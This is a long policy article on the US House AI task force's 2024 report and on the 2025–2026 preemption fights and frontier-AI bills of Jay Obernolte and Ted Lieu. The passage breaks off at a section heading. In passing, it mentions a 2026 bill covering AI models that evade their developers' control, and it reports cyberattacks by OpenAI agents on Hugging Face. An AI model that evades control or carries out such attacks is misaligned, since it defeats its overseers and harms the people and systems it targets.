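# The House Bipartisan Task Force on AI: its 2024 report and the views of Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu

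## How the task force was formed and how it worked

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, twelve from each party, who studied AI policy from February to December 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The task force's final report had 273 pages and more than 80 policy recommendations, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). By December 2026, Obernolte and Lieu each had a bill on the most capable AI models before Congress, and they disagreed over how far federal law should limit what the states may do.

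### Why House leaders created it

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Congress had by then discussed AI for a year. Attempts to pass AI bills had stalled despite many high-level forums and proposals, Reuters reported in *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had held some of those forums behind closed doors, the law firm DLA Piper noted in *US House of Representatives launches AI task force*.

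The executive branch was moving faster than Congress. President Biden had signed an executive order on the risks of AI in October 2023, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies determine whether foreign entities were using American data centers to train AI models. That month, a robocall imitating Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote for him in the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded within weeks by declaring calls with AI-generated voices illegal.

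Johnson and Jeffries asked for a comprehensive report containing guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). The members were to develop the proposals in consultation with the House committees that have jurisdiction over each subject. Both leaders wanted the country to keep its lead in AI, and both wanted "guardrails", but Johnson emphasized competitiveness and national security, while Jeffries emphasized sharing the gains fairly and stopping "bad actors". Neither specified what the guardrails should be. After the first meeting, Johnson told Fox News that working this out was the task force's job (*House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*).

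Lieu told reporters that he and Obernolte, the task force's chairs, expected several years of work, with different bills each year on different topics, as Axios reported in *Lieu on the House AI working group* (2024). Obernolte told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that he expected a few bills over ten years rather than a single enormous one like the one he said the European Union had passed. He thought some near-term threats needed an answer immediately, while Congress had more time to get the law right on others.

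### What a task force can and cannot do

Most of the House's legislative work happens in standing committees, which are permanent panels, named in the chamber's rules, that consider bills, recommend measures to the full House and oversee federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, classes task forces as informal groups. The Speaker refers each introduced bill to the standing committee with jurisdiction, according to the House's manual, *House Practice*. A task force that party leaders have simply appointed receives no bills and cannot send any to the full House, so Obernolte and Lieu could recommend a law but needed others to take it up.

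House leaders have still found task forces useful. Thomas P. "Tip" O'Neill, a Democratic Speaker in the 1970s and 1980s, used them to build consensus, draft legislation and involve junior members and members from outside the relevant committee, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Use of Task Forces in the House*. AI suited a task force because it affected almost every committee's work, and hardly any committee could claim sole jurisdiction over it.

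The name "task force" alone is little guide to a group's powers, because the House can also establish task forces formally, as it did in 2024 to investigate the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. The AI task force is not on the U.S. House of Representatives' list of *Committees No Longer Standing*. The assassination task force is the only body on the list from the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), and its entry links to its official hearing documents.

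The House can also set up a select committee to examine a particular matter. The Speaker appoints its members, and it may or may not have power over legislation. Obernolte later asked for such a committee.

### The members and the two chairs

Each leader appointed twelve members. Together, the 24 members sat on twenty House committees, according to the final report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024).

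| Party | Members |
|---|---|
| Republicans | Jay Obernolte (chair), Darrell Issa and Michelle Steel (California); Neal Dunn, Kat Cammack, Scott Franklin and Laurel Lee (Florida); French Hill (Arkansas); Michael Cloud (Texas); Ben Cline (Virginia); Eric Burlison (Missouri); Rich McCormick (Georgia) |
| Democrats | Ted Lieu (co-chair), Anna Eshoo, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs (California); Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (New York); Bill Foster (Illinois); Suzanne Bonamici (Oregon); Don Beyer (Virginia); Haley Stevens (Michigan); Valerie Foushee (North Carolina); Brittany Pettersen (Colorado) |

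Some members knew parts of the subject first-hand. Beyer was then a graduate student studying machine learning, FedScoop reported in *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. Bera is a physician and had questions about medical software, such as whether a hospital algorithm tested on patients in San Francisco would work in rural Alabama, and how much an approval means once the algorithm has changed.

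Obernolte had the most direct training in AI. He studied engineering and computer science, took a master's degree in AI in 1997 and later earned a doctorate in public administration, according to a Bloomberg Government profile, *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). The Ripon Society, a Republican-leaning policy group, described him in *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025) as the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI. He founded a video game developer, FarSight Studios, at 20. He later served as mayor of Big Bear Lake and in California's state assembly, where he worked on a major data privacy measure, before winning his seat in Congress in 2020.

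Lieu has a computer science degree and called himself "a recovering Computer Science major" when the leaders announced the group. He was also in his party's leadership, as vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus.

### Sessions and witnesses

The first meeting, in Johnson's office, was closed to the public. Obernolte told Fox News that some later sessions would be closed too, because he wanted members to feel free to ask questions that might show hesitancy or ignorance. He expected other sessions to follow the usual committee format, with witnesses and formal questioning.

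At that first meeting, members raised deepfakes in elections, unfair bias and intellectual property. They also discussed two forms federal regulation might take. One was a broad new licensing scheme, which Obernolte associated with Europe. The other was sectoral regulation, in which the agency that already regulates a field, such as medicine or banking, also regulates AI in that field. A year later, Obernolte argued for sectoral regulation to the Ripon Society, saying that risk depends on use and that something unacceptable in a medical device may be harmless in a video game.

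The task force met 25 times in 2024. Bloomberg Government reported that Obernolte dropped the custom of running meetings by seniority and party. Issa, a Republican, said that Obernolte did not push his own conclusions and encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves. Ocasio-Cortez, one of the best-known left-wing Democrats, called the setting "pretty collaborative". Obernolte also had members to dinner at his home on Capitol Hill, as he had done in the state assembly.

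The task force did most of its work topic by topic. An appendix to its report lists panels of outside witnesses, round tables and meetings with government officials. Agriculture has a chapter in the report but no session of its own in that list, so the task force must have based the chapter on other sources.

The session on state and federal law shows how the chairs balanced a panel. It covered preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, a standard that they may not exceed. A moratorium, in this debate, is a ban on state AI laws or their enforcement for a fixed period, with or without federal rules in their place. The four witnesses included Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who has argued for holding back state AI laws, and Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University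 law professor who wants firmer legal limits on technology companies. Members could test the two men's arguments against each other on preemption, an issue that later divided the task force's chairs.

The round tables brought in people with far more at stake commercially, along with some of their critics. Participants included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI; and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most regulation of AI. The critics included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

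The task force's panels probably followed the format of a hearing, with written statements and questions, but were not public hearings in the official sense. The task force wrote of "multiple hearings" in its report, and Bloomberg Government counted 25 "hearings and roundtables". But the report's appendix lists panels, and the House's own list of former committees and their hearing records has no entry for the task force. In the *Submitted Statement of Brandon Pugh* (2024), published by the R Street Institute, Pugh, who worked there, thanked the members for inviting him to a "task force meeting", the session of 28 June 2024 on privacy, transparency and identity. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2024), in which its senior fellow urged lawmakers to aim privacy rules at harms and specific bad actions. Only the first meeting is known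 for certain to have been closed, and it is unclear how much of the others the public could watch.

### From draft bills to a final report

While the report was being drafted, Obernolte expected it to recommend specific legislation. He told MeriTalk that members had just discussed 13 AI bills that the task force might support, but the published report recommended none by name. Axios reported in *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) that disagreements over wording had made naming bills counterproductive. Foster, the Illinois Democrat, told FedScoop for *House AI task force releases final report* that earlier drafts had singled out individual bills, while the final text mostly flagged issues that Congress might want to consider.

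Later descriptions make this less clear. Beyer said in May 2025 that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific proposals, and Nextgov wrote that the report itself had endorsed more than a dozen bills. Foster's account of the drafts makes it more likely that the members agreed on those bills among themselves and then left the list out of the published report. When Johnson and Jeffries received the report on 17 December 2024, Jeffries's office described it in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* as containing guiding principles and forward-looking recommendations. The description did not mention bipartisan policy proposals, the third element of the February mandate.

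NOTUS reported in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* that the task force adopted its recommendations unanimously, even though the group included both Ocasio-Cortez and conservatives such as Cloud. Lieu called the report "only the first step".

### After the 118th Congress

At the press conference for the report's release, Obernolte said the group's future was still unclear. He was in talks with Johnson about continuing it, and the members had already met President-elect Trump's transition team. Bera hoped the leaders would either extend the task force or turn it into a more formal select subcommittee.

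By February 2025 Obernolte was pressing for a select committee, but the standing committees resisted. He told Axios for *What we're hearing* (2025) that they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. He did not mind if the House referred every bill to two or three existing committees, so long as some group, which he repeatedly called a "nucleus", existed to get legislation started. He told FedScoop for *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* that it might be a working group, a task force or a select committee.

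None of these happened that year. In late May Beyer said that members of both parties were encouraging Johnson to create a second task force, but he did not know whether Johnson would. By then, sponsors had reintroduced all the bills that the first task force had backed, but no committee had taken one up. Some of the bills had cleared their committees in the previous Congress but never got a vote of the full House, "for strange but real reasons", as Beyer put it.

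On 9 December 2025, Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, to meet throughout 2026, with Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey as co-chairs. He said Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). This was a partisan charge that left out Obernolte's efforts to keep the group going, but the task force still had no bipartisan successor nearly a year after its report. Jeffries promised key roles on the commission to the task force's former Democratic members, while its Republicans had no part in it.

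Former members of the task force kept working together informally. On 16 September 2026, six of them, including Obernolte and Lieu, joined four colleagues in a letter urging House leaders to act immediately on AI legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), linked the letter to cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that dozens of bipartisan bills had already come out of committee and that others were ready for committee consideration. In November, Beyer and two other members, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, founded a bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides, in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), presented it as the first of its kind in Congress.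 A caucus is also an informal group, with no more power than the task force had to send a bill to the House floor.

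## What the December 2024 report agreed and what it left out

The task force's members agreed more on how Congress should approach regulating AI than on which laws it should pass. Their report has fifteen chapters, 66 key findings and 253 numbered pages, or 273 pages with the front matter. It probably makes 85 recommendations. The overview lists 85, and the chairs' letter to Johnson and Jeffries gives the same total, but the introduction gives 89.

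### The seven principles

The report opens with seven principles for lawmakers:

1. Work out whether an AI issue is new.
2. Promote AI innovation.
3. Protect people against AI's risks and harms.
4. Have the government lead in using AI responsibly.
5. Rely on sectoral regulation.
6. Proceed incrementally.
7. Keep humans at the center of AI policy.

The first principle is that lawmakers should check, before drafting a bill, whether AI has created a new issue by doing something that nothing could do before, significantly changed an old issue, or hardly affected it. A new capability is more likely to need a new law. Existing law may already deal with an old problem, in which case a special AI law would only duplicate it.

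Privacy shows how the test works. The harms the task force listed included the murder of Amy Boyer, a New Hampshire woman whose killer had bought her employer's address, and the theft of children's data in a cyberattack on Minneapolis's public schools. The members described no role for AI in either case. But AI has increased the demand for data. Developers copy text from websites whose owners ask them not to, and some companies have rewritten their privacy policies so that they can train models on their users' data. Older law still offers some protection here, because the Federal Trade Commission had warned that quietly loosening a privacy policy could be unfair or deceptive.

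Privacy is an old issue that AI has made worse, and the task force's members recommended privacy legislation that is "generally applicable and technology-neutral" rather than a separate AI privacy law. They also recommended ways to give developers access to data while protecting the people it describes. *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, from the technology trade group NetChoice, points out that the members did not recommend how to balance state and federal privacy law.

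The case for sectoral regulation is that an agency with decades of experience regulating medicines or banks understands what can go wrong there. The agency also needs to understand AI, so the members recommended giving regulators more expertise and resources. Incrementalism meant passing narrower laws as problems became clear.

Business groups liked this approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) described it as close to the Chamber's own call for rules that depend on sector and risk. Omaar and Castro (2024) wrote in *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision* that policymakers had long struggled to state a coherent vision. Iyer and Hendrix (2024) collected fifteen responses in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. In one of them, Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for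 Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, praised the members, saying they had been precise about what to regulate, who should do it and how.

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, objected in the same collection that the approach was "ex-post", meaning that the government would act only after harm had occurred. She wanted transparency requirements and safety measures early in a product's development. Her objection is not quite fair to sectoral regulation, since some agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, review certain products before anyone can sell them. It is much stronger for general-purpose models. A model that can write code, give medical advice and draft contracts belongs to no sector until someone puts it to use, so under a purely sectoral system no agency is responsible for checking it before release.

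### What the fifteen chapters cover

Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) went through the report chapter by chapter in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*. The table below gives the main points.

| Chapter | Pages | Main findings or recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Government use | 1–22 | Agencies should disclose how they use AI and hire more experts |
| Federal preemption of state law | 23–30 | Congress should commission a study of existing laws |
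| Data privacy | 31–38 | Privacy law should apply to all technologies |
| National security | 39–53 | Congress should oversee military AI; the Pentagon should train its workforce |
| Research, development and standards | 54–77 | Congress should support research and better methods of evaluating AI |
| Civil rights and civil liberties | 78–86 | People should stay involved in significant decisions; regulators need resources |
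| Education and workforce | 87–110 | Schools should teach AI literacy; workers need new routes into AI jobs |
| Intellectual property | 111–136 | The government should clarify how current law applies and act on deepfakes |
| Content authenticity | 137–154 | No single tool will solve the problem of synthetic media |
| Open and closed systems | 155–161 | Evidence for restricting open models is limited |
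| Energy usage and data centers | 162–175 | AI strains power grids but can also help to run them |
| Small business | 176–184 | Small firms need AI literacy and lighter compliance burdens |
| Agriculture | 185–199 | Cost, skills and poor connectivity slow adoption |
| Healthcare | 200–220 | Congress should encourage safe, transparent AI and support research |
| Financial services | 221–238 | Regulators need expertise; consumer protections should stay |

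A chapter's length is a poor guide to how much its subject later mattered in Congress. The chapter on open and closed systems is the shortest, at seven pages, and the one on preemption is eight. The chapter on intellectual property is the longest, at 26 pages, but the members declined to propose changes to copyright law while so many lawsuits over AI training were pending.

Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty, called that decision "exactly wrong" in her response to Iyer and Hendrix. She argued that waiting for the courts would let an industry establish itself on material it had taken without permission. The members had also repeated AI companies' argument that honoring creators' rights over training data could be extremely hard at scale. Radsch answered that calculating the calories in food had been hard too, and the government requires food producers to do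 it. Waiting for the courts spared Congress from legislating on a question that existing law might settle, but the delay harmed writers and artists.

Radsch was also surprised to find antitrust and competition only in the one-page appendix on areas for future exploration. A few companies already dominated chips, computing power and data, and she thought this concentration threatened innovation and national security.

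Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the report's account of AI bias but wanted stronger remedies. The task force members wrote that bias can come from a system's design, its training data or its users' mistakes. They recommended that agencies understand and guard against discriminatory results, that affected people get some transparency, and that developers work on standards to reduce bias. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and had spoken to the task force, asked for regular testing and a ban on biased AI. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted developers to assess a system's effects before deploying it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law both pointed to a bill that Congress could take up, the AI Civil Rights Act. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry,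 was harsher. She thought the members had only touched on harms and offered few meaningful remedies, while leaning heavily towards faster adoption.

### Preemption: the options without a choice

On preemption, the members explained what Congress could do but did not recommend an option. They described two ways federal law can override state law. In express preemption, Congress writes a statute that explicitly displaces certain state laws. In implied preemption, a court infers that a federal law displaces a state law because nobody could obey both, because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or because federal rules cover the whole field. A federal AI law that never mentioned the states could still invalidate some of their laws, and finding out which ones might take years of litigation.

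The argument for uniform rules is mainly about cost. A company that offers one product nationwide may face different requirements in each state, and small companies are least able to afford the lawyers this requires. The members made this point most directly about privacy, finding that the patchwork of state laws disproportionately burdened small businesses. But states can fit their laws to local needs and experiment, and a bad rule does less damage in one state than if Congress had imposed it on the whole country.

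Congress could also choose between uniform national rules, a federal floor and a federal ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states may require employers to pay more. Federal law on medical devices is closer to a ceiling because it generally bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones. Congress could combine these forms, for example by setting a ceiling for one kind of AI rule and leaving states free to make others.

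The remaining option was a moratorium. Supporters often call this a "learning period", because lawmakers would watch the technology develop before deciding how to regulate it. The members warned that a temporary ban can become permanent. This happened after 1998, when Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

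The chapter's only recommendation is that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws that apply to AI across sectors.

Adam Thierer, one of the task force's witnesses on this question, wrote that the report "completely punts" on it. He liked the report's flexible approach elsewhere but feared that state laws could make it irrelevant. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024, a similar bill had almost passed in Connecticut, and another was circulating in Texas. The growing patchwork of state laws was also his main concern in the podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024). In April 2025, he asked a House working group for a learning period moratorium, which the task force's members had warned about (Thierer, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

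Cody Venzke of the ACLU drew the opposite conclusion from the chapter, arguing that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. He reasoned that states had long been the first to try out protections against new technology, and that broad preemption would leave harms without a remedy. Castro read the chapter as highlighting the benefits of a single national framework.

Three informed readers interpreted the chapter very differently, which suggests how carefully the members had avoided choosing. Thierer was right that they had avoided it, but they probably would not have stayed unanimous if they had chosen. The study was also sensible to request, because Congress could not know what a preemption clause would remove without a list of the laws that already apply to AI. Its weakness was timing, since the states were already legislating and had no reason to wait.

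### What the report has on severe risks

The members dealt with dangerous AI mainly through three subjects: open models, military use and evaluation.

An open model is one whose developer publishes its code or, more importantly, its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and the developer cannot take them back. The members thought openness helps research, competition and small companies, but also lets criminals misuse models, helps foreign adversaries catch up, and worsens existing harms such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. On balance, they found limited evidence for restricting open models, but left room for restrictions later. They also called for evaluating whether models might help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

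Supporters of open models were delighted. Alliance for the Future's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech* called the findings excellent for people building something new with AI. But the finding was about the evidence at the end of 2024, and a lack of evidence is less reassuring when the methods for gathering it are poor.

The members acknowledged that AI evaluations were poor. In a summary of their view, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, said evaluation often relied more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. The members wanted Congress to support research on evaluation and the development of standards, with industry in the lead and decisions based on technical merit. Although it comes in a chapter on research and standards, this may be the report's most useful recommendation for severe risks, because a law that applies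 only to models with dangerous capabilities needs a reliable way to identify those models.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the members recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. They wanted the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead in holding hearings, bearing in mind that not every lawmaker is an AI expert. They also wanted American forces to be able to use military AI anywhere, including where an enemy was contesting their access.

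Much less of the report covers catastrophic risk from AI itself. The word "catastrophic" appears once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety*. The chapter-by-chapter account by Kudrin and colleagues includes no recommendation on AI systems escaping human control. The closest is the civil rights chapter's advice to keep people involved in significant decisions, which is about discrimination. The privacy chapter mentions the UK's AI Safety Institute, but in connection with a test of secure computation it ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. That test was about sharing access to models and private data safely, not about dangerous capabilities.

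The Center for AI Policy, which worked to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, had at first welcomed the report. In *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report*, the center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called it a critical step forward for congressional oversight and singled out its support for standards and evaluations. He later wrote an opinion piece in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, about the extreme risks that he thought the members had failed to address. The two statements are compatible, because the members had backed research that would help to measure severe risks but no rules for a developer whose model turned out to pose one.

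Chilson approved of the same omission. He wrote that the members had rejected "AI doom" scenarios and put demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. "Rejected" is too strong for a subject that the report barely discusses, and the report's first principle conflicts with his reading. A model that let an amateur make a biological weapon would be a new issue under the members' own test, or at least a greatly changed one. A preference for demonstrable harms also works badly for a disaster that Congress would want to prevent from ever happening.

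Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, argued in her response to Iyer and Hendrix that the real "x-risk" was the lack of data privacy, because it exposed people to surveillance and political manipulation. The term "x-risk" is usually reserved for threats to humanity's existence.

### What happened to the recommendations

In February 2025, Kudrin and colleagues doubted that the report would shape what Congress did. The new administration wanted light regulation, and President Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They thought progress was most likely in areas such as training, energy and national security, where both parties had reasons to act.

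Congress acted fastest on intimate deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. The task force had recommended better remedies for victims, and Obernolte and others had named the problem as one that needed more immediate action, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not itself give victims a right to sue the person responsible. Senators had introduced the bill in June 2024, six months before the report, so the task force can claim only to have supported the idea.

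Within months of the report, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill without waiting for the preemption study. The Senate struck it out on 1 July 2025. Hung (2026) treats the vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium, but also as evidence of lasting pressure to move power over AI from the states to Washington. Members of Congress were now arguing over which state laws to override without the inventory the task force had asked for.

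The executive branch continued to support evaluation, but with a change of emphasis. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name broadly fits the report's language on standards, but the department can also close the office unless Congress establishes it in law.

The National Science Foundation had been running a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024, to give researchers outside the large companies access to computing power, data and models. Obernolte said in early 2025 that he wanted to write it into law, and he and Beyer introduced a bill to do that in March. By late May, committees had taken up none of the task force's bills. In September 2026, both men were still pressing House leaders to act on AI legislation.

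## Obernolte's case for one national rulebook

By the summer of 2026, Obernolte wanted states and specialist agencies to regulate how people use AI, and Congress alone to regulate how companies develop the models. He had favored sectoral regulation for years. His position on model development formed during a long fight over state AI laws, in which he backed a ten-year ban on such laws with no accompanying federal rules, then a three-year ban with some federal rules, and then a much narrower ban with no end date.

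### Which risks he takes seriously

In March 2023 Obernolte told The New York Times that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that AI's chief dangers would not come from evil robots with red lasers for eyes. As the task force's chair, he stressed more immediate dangers, such as intimate deepfakes. His preference for sectoral regulation fits this view of risk because it ties the rules to how people use AI.

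By 2026 Obernolte was also legislating against dangers that exist before anyone has put a model to a particular use. The bill he introduced that July covers models that help someone make a biological weapon and models that evade their developers' control. In his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". He still worried about overregulation, and said in the same statement that oversight must not undermine American innovation.

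Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a wider shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities that Bullock calls unprecedented. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security. Mythos may have hardened Obernolte's view too, but it cannot be the only reason, because people in Congress had been expecting his bill for some time.

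### Why model development would belong to Congress

A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere. It can change a chatbot's settings for users in one state, but training a separate model for each state would be prohibitively expensive. If states regulate training, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the official title of Obernolte's bill, which refers to frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

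This is a good argument for uniform rules on development. It does not settle how strict those rules should be, and it gives Congress no reason to remove state rules before writing its own.

His allies also argue from competition with China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed both of his 2026 proposals, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote those proposals with him, no longer accepts this argument. In December 2026, she answered in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that California's law on frontier models had been in force since January and the state was still home to many of the world's top AI companies. Eleven months under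 one fairly light law is thin evidence about the effect of fifty laws, but it counts against the claim that any state rule would make the country lose its lead.

### The moratorium and the executive order

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This was the first serious attempt to limit such laws, and it included no national rules to replace them. Obernolte voted for the bill, five months after his task force had warned that temporary bans can become permanent. He sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium originated.

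Republicans on the committee argued that a moratorium would motivate Congress to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single federal law. Trahan attacked this reasoning the day before the House vote, in remarks released by House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025). She said that the committee had written a privacy bill together, and that Republican leaders killed it as soon as large technology companies lobbied against it. She called the moratorium "blanket immunity". Her example supports her objection, because companies that face no state laws have less reason to ask Congress for a federal law.

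The moratorium also faced a procedural problem in the Senate, where a budget bill can pass by a simple majority but can't include provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the clause so that states wanting money from a federal broadband program would have to comply with the moratorium, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

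The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributed its defeat to the way supporters had drafted it to fit the budget rules, and denied that nearly every senator was against banning state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted with the majority to remove it and later promised to bring it back.

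President Trump then took up the cause. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026). The White House tried and failed to add a ban on state AI laws to a defense bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, in Trahan's account, directed the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws.

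An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress to act. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the White House published a framework in March 2026 asking lawmakers to preempt state AI laws that the administration considered unduly burdensome, while leaving room for some general state laws and for states' own use of AI. States kept legislating in the meantime, and in May Illinois lawmakers passed a bill that requires yearly independent safety audits of frontier AI companies.

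Obernolte strengthened his position in his party on 15 April 2026, when House Republicans elected him chair of their policy committee by voice vote. His only opponent, Claudia Tenney of New York, had withdrawn (McCarthy and Hill, 2026, *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role*).

### How the Great American AI Act draft worked

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment before it is formally introduced. Trahan had attacked the moratorium a year earlier, but this proposal paired preemption with federal duties for AI companies. The two sponsors argued in a Bloomberg Law article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy could last only "if it's written by both parties". Two Republicans and two Democrats joined them. In an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix (2026), 65% of Americans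 and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The draft put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that made the most capable models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each would have to publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to the death or injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Each company would have to explain in its plan how it would judge that risk, protect its model's weights from theft and handle models that it used only internally.

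According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It would also have to hire a private auditor, licensed by the center, to check whether it was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could go to court alongside the federal government.

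The audits were the most ambitious part of the draft and the easiest to criticize. The developer would choose its own auditor, and nobody could sue the auditor over losses caused by a model it had audited. The main check on a lenient auditor would be the center's power to revoke its license, which makes the center's staff and budget important. The sponsors proposed raising the center's funding from $15 million a year to $100 million. The fines were also modest for the biggest companies, since a full year at the maximum rate comes to $365 million, less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

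### Which state laws would fall

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). States could still regulate the use and deployment of AI and apply general laws, such as those on civil rights or product liability.

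The ban would have removed California's AB 2013, for example, which requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train their models. The law meets both conditions because it is specifically about AI and choosing training data is part of developing a model. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirmed that the law would be removed and defended this on the grounds that AB 2013 applies to companies of every size, including startups and open-source developers, whereas the draft would concentrate reporting on frontier companies.

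But the draft offered no real substitute. Under it, frontier developers would publish reports on matters such as a model's intended uses and risks, and the sponsors' summary of those reports does not mention training data. A novelist who wanted to know whether a company had trained on her books would have lost a source of information.

A Connecticut law regulates the use of AI. It bars companion chatbots, which keep up a continuing relationship with a person, from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior (Fortune, 2026). The law covers a product that a company offers to the public, regardless of how the company trained the model behind it. DLA Piper concluded in *US Federal* that the draft would not affect laws on companion chatbots.

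The sponsors were less clear about the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office listed them as laws the draft would "federalize", separately from those it would preempt. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override them. Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. All three laws regulate developers, so states would probably have had to stop enforcing them and rely on the similar federal duties.

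### The objections to the draft

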